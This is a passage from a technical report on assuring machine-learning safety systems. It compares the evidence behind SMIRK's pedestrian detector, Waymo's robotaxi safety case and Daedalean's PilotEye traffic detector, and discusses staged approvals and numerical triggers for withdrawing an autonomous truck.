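|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Misses within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Sequences of five images with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

(The detection rates look low because Borg and colleagues divide by all images, including those without a pedestrian. Of the images with one, the network alone detects 99.9%, and the network with the monitor 98.0%.)

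The network alone produces too many false positives. The monitor corrects this, but within 50 metres it raises the number of images with a missed pedestrian from 165 to 2,927. That is about nine new misses for each false positive it removes. The ratio would be different on a real road, since 97% of the verification images show a pedestrian and few contain any other object. With the monitor, the system meets all four limits in the table, but it doesn't meet the original requirement that at most 1% of sequences have two or more misses.

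The results for separate groups show a more serious problem. With the monitor on, misses of the woman rise from 74 to 87, and misses of the boy from 4,126 to 4,329, most of them beyond 80 metres. Misses of the road worker rise from 54 to 2,600. All the new misses occur within 50 metres. If the woman, boy and worker appear equally often at that range, the system misses the worker in about 9% of his images, which is above the 7% limit.

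The figures in the training data wore casual or business clothes, so the monitor probably treated work clothes as unfamiliar. SMIRK is required to reject input that doesn't resemble the training data, and rejecting the worker arguably meets that requirement. Borg and colleagues examine the results for children in detail, as the most troublesome group, but not those for the worker.

A single rejected image could stop the running system from braking at all, because an object stays rejected once the monitor has rejected it. In the system tests, the team ran 25 scenarios with pedestrians, then repeated them with every number shifted by up to 10%, and SMIRK braked in all 50 runs. But only eight of those runs involved the worker, and eight successes can't exclude a failure rate of 31%. In two of the original 25 scenarios, the car still hit the pedestrian, once at 15.99 metres per second after starting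 at 16. Both count as passes because the requirement is only to start braking.

This case relies almost entirely on tests with simulated images, supported by good process records. It includes no field data, and it has no proofs because Borg and colleagues consider formal methods too immature for a network this complex. It also has no evidence that results from the simulator hold on real roads. The simulator gives every pedestrian the same radar signature, for example, and Borg and colleagues stress that nobody should use SMIRK in a real vehicle.

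They combine the evidence by judgement, and three of them agreed at a meeting that the system tests had succeeded. Each requirement has to pass separately. An assessor should next ask for each figure's results within 50 metres with the monitor on, and for many more braking runs with people in work clothes. The full results are public, so anyone can find the problem with the road worker.

### Waymo: a published method and an audit

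Waymo has published its method for building a safety case but not the case itself. The case's top claim is the absence of unreasonable risk. *Expanding the Classical V-Model for the Development of Complex Systems Incorporating AI* (2025) describes how the company identifies hazards and sets acceptance criteria, such as avoiding incidents, completing journeys and obeying driving rules. Before a release, the company can only predict that the cars will be safe enough, and data from service later show whether the prediction was right.

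The method has followed the same basic steps since at least 2020, when *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) described a readiness review followed by checks on whether the vehicles meet the measures on which the approval relied. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Discusses How It Knows When Robotaxis Are Safe To Deploy* (2025) reports that in June 2025 Waymo also described the governance structure behind its release decisions.

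The balance of evidence has changed much more. According to *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), Waymo had driven just over 20 million miles on public roads by then, mostly with a trained operator in the driver's seat, so its safety case had to rely on simulation, closed-course tests and supervised driving. By June 2026 it had driven 271.3 million driverless miles, so field data can now be the main evidence in cities where its cars already operate. For a new city or vehicle, Waymo still has to rely on testing and on the argument that its earlier record applies.

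Waymo (2025) reports that TÜV SÜD, a testing and certification company, audited how Waymo manages its safety case. The auditors reviewed policy documents and interviewed staff. They confirmed that the safety case programme follows an industry consortium's guidance and meets ISO 15026-2, the part of the assurance standard that covers safety cases.

The audit is process evidence about Waymo's safety case. It lowers the chance that the company neglects its own rules, but Waymo's account includes no verdict from the auditors on whether the cars are safe enough. A safety case can have every part a standard requires and still depend on a false premise. To judge how much a pass is worth, an assessor would need to know how often weak safety cases pass.

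TÜV SÜD also audited Waymo's remote assistance, in which a person gives a car more information about an unusual scene. Waymo says the car stays in control throughout. But Waymo's crash record comes from cars and remote staff working together, so it may not apply to a service with fewer or less well-trained staff.

An assessor should next ask how Waymo's predictions before each release compared with what happened afterwards. These comparisons could supply the starting confidence that conservative Bayesian inference needs, because they would show how often the company's method is right. But the record would grow slowly. Even if ten out of ten predictions were right, the method's true success rate could still be as low as 74% at 95% confidence.

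### PilotEye: learning assurance in the air

Between 2020 and 2021, the European aviation regulator EASA and the Swiss company Daedalean wrote two reports on learning assurance, the agency's term for showing that a team has trained and checked a network soundly. The first introduced a W-shaped assurance cycle. Engineers often draw ordinary development as a V, with design steps down one side and matching checks up the other. The W adds steps for managing data, training the network and verifying the result. EASA says the second report covered topics that the first had left out.

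Daedalean has since tried to certify a product, PilotEye, which it developed with the American manufacturer Avidyne. PilotEye uses cameras and a neural network to find other aircraft and warn the pilot. AIN (2025), an aviation news service, reported in June 2025 that the American and European regulators had completed two of four audits and Daedalean expected certification by the end of the year. Such audits normally cover planning, development, verification and a final review, in that order, so the regulators still had to audit the verification. In October 2025 AOPA, an American pilots' association, still described PilotEye as undergoing certification.

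The developers are seeking approval at design assurance level C, the middle of aviation's five levels. The target is modest because PilotEye only warns the pilot and adds to existing traffic-avoidance systems. But AOPA also lists birds, gliders and parachutes among the hazards PilotEye scans for. Existing systems mostly rely on radio signals from other aircraft, and birds and parachutes send none. The pilot's eyes are the only backup for those two hazards, so the existing equipment can't justify a lower target for the network.

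This certification appears to rest mainly on process evidence, with flight tests in support. Aerospace Testing International reports that Avidyne has flown hundreds of hours with PilotEye and that the system can detect a Cessna 172 at two miles. If two such aircraft approach head-on at 120 miles per hour each, the pilot has 30 seconds to react. The flight hours provide little evidence about rare failures. Even 900 hours without a dangerous miss would show only that such misses happen less often than about once every 300 hours, and most of those hours may have involved no other aircraft nearby.

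A team should also look for false associations that a network has learned. Aviation Week's *Daedalean Advances First AI Applications With EASA Project* describes a network that mistook a traffic cone for a helicopter. Its training images showed a helicopter model whose rotor pylon has a similar triangular shape. Explainability methods, which indicate which parts of an image led to an output, can reveal such an association. SMIRK's network also had trouble with cones, which caused about twice as many false positives as spheres in the developers' own tests without the monitor.

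Proofs could add another kind of evidence for some aviation functions. In a separate project, ForMuLA, EASA and Collins Aerospace studied how formal methods could help meet the agency's objectives for learning assurance. EASA says these objectives concern the stability of both the learning algorithm and the trained network. A stable learning algorithm produces a similar network when the training data change slightly, and a stable network gives similar outputs for similar inputs.

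Collins Aerospace (2023) applied the methods to a function that estimates how much longer a part will last. A useful property to verify might be that a small sensor error never changes the estimate by more than ten flight hours. If the network has only a few sensor inputs, a verifier may be able to cover the whole range of normal operation, which isn't feasible for PilotEye's camera images.

An assessor of PilotEye should ask for detection rates by object type, distance and background, calculated from separate encounters rather than video frames. Birds and parachutes deserve particular attention because the other equipment is least likely to detect them.

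### The three cases side by side

| | SMIRK | Waymo | PilotEye |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | The pedestrian recogniser meets its requirements in a narrow simulated setting | The service poses no unreasonable risk | The traffic detector satisfies the rules for level C |
| Main evidence | Tests on simulated images | Field data in established cities; testing and prediction in new ones | Process records and audits, supported by flight tests |
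| Thin or missing | Field data, proofs, any link from simulator to road | Public access to the case itself; an independent verdict on its claim | Published failure rates; experience in service |
| How people combine it | Judgement, one requirement at a time | Judgement, within a governance structure | Regulators' judgement of whether the product complies |
| Next question | How often does the system miss people in work clothes at close range? | How accurate were the predictions for earlier releases? | How often does it miss objects that send no signal? |

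None of the three projects has published an overall confidence figure, which is reasonable given how little the methods for calculating one have been validated. But a weak result can still disappear into an average when each requirement is judged separately. In SMIRK, for example, the requirement for misses was an average over all pedestrians.

### Restricted operation first

Some evidence comes only from service, so a regulator can't have all of it before approving a system. A common solution is to approve a narrow use first and widen it as evidence accumulates. California does this with Waymo. On 17 March 2025, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles allowed the company to operate in more of the San Francisco Peninsula, including San José, according to Waymo's letter to the California Public Utilities Commission. On 21 November 2025, the department approved a larger expansion. In a later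 letter, Waymo says this approval covers more of northern and southern California, including San Diego and Sacramento, and allows it to deploy another vehicle, the Ojai. After each approval, Waymo asked the commission to approve an updated passenger safety plan.

The November decision allows Waymo to add a new city and a new vehicle at once. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that San Diego is no harder for the system than the cities where it already operates, and 90% confident that the Ojai is no worse than the current vehicle. The confidence that both are true could be as low as 80%. As with the yard truck's retrained network, this lower confidence can greatly increase the amount of new evidence needed. Waymo could test one change at a time by first running the Ojai in cities where the company already has a long record, which the approval permits.

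A restriction also limits what the operator can learn. If the yard truck works only by day, the operator needs another source of evidence about its safety at night before lifting the restriction, such as night work with a driver who can take over.

A robotaxi may have a driver in the seat because the law requires one, not because the evidence for its safety is weak. *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026) explains that the cars in that service have private hire licences, which require a human driver. Britain has offered a permit for driverless services since May 2026, but by early September no operator had used it.

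### Triggers for withdrawal

An arrangement for widening an approval in stages should also cover the possibility that evidence from service turns out badly. The operator and the regulator should agree in advance what would make them restrict or stop the service. Otherwise, they will be deciding how many failures are acceptable after they know how many there were, and when stopping has become expensive.

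Britain is still working on its own criteria, and the government's draft safety principles require self-driving vehicles to be as safe as a careful and competent human driver. techUK, in *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*, welcomes the decision to base the principles on driving behaviour rather than numerical targets. Clinch and Chamberlayne, in *Stewarts Responds To Department For Transport*, explain that the principles will guide initial authorisation and a yearly assessment of the fleet, and might also inform decisions on sanctions.

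A standard based on behaviour can justify action early, because a single case of driving through a red light may be enough. It is less useful for deciding how many smaller errors are too many. A yearly assessment can also be slow. If the new loading routine described earlier raised the truck network's pfd to 0.00115, the network would miss about 17 people or objects in a year of 14,600 demands.

The truck's owner could also use a numerical trigger. The table shows the probability that the owner would withdraw the truck within 3,000 demands, or 75 days, under each of three rules. It assumes that the demands are independent and that the log records every miss.

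| Rule | Network at 1 in 10,000 | Network at 1 in 1,000 | Network at 1 in 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdraw after one miss | 26% | 95% | 99.8% |
| Withdraw after two misses | 4% | 80% | 98% |
| Withdraw after three misses | 0.4% | 58% | 94% |

Over a full year, the first rule would have a 77% chance of stopping a network that meets the engineers' goal. The third would leave a network at the owner's limit in service more than 40% of the time. A sensible compromise is to investigate after one miss and put a driver back in the cab after two. Even then, a network that meets the goal would have about a 43% chance of being withdrawn unnecessarily during the year, or about 17% if the count restarts every 3,000 demands.

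Counting misses is too slow for some problems. The owner should stop the truck immediately after a collision. The owner should also stop it if the network misses a crouching person, because the emergency stop fails in 30% of those cases and the next miss could be fatal. If an assumption behind the safety case stops being true, the owner should restrict the truck even if there are no misses in the log. This could happen when engineers install a retrained network, the loading routine changes, or workers start wearing clothes that rarely appear in the test images.
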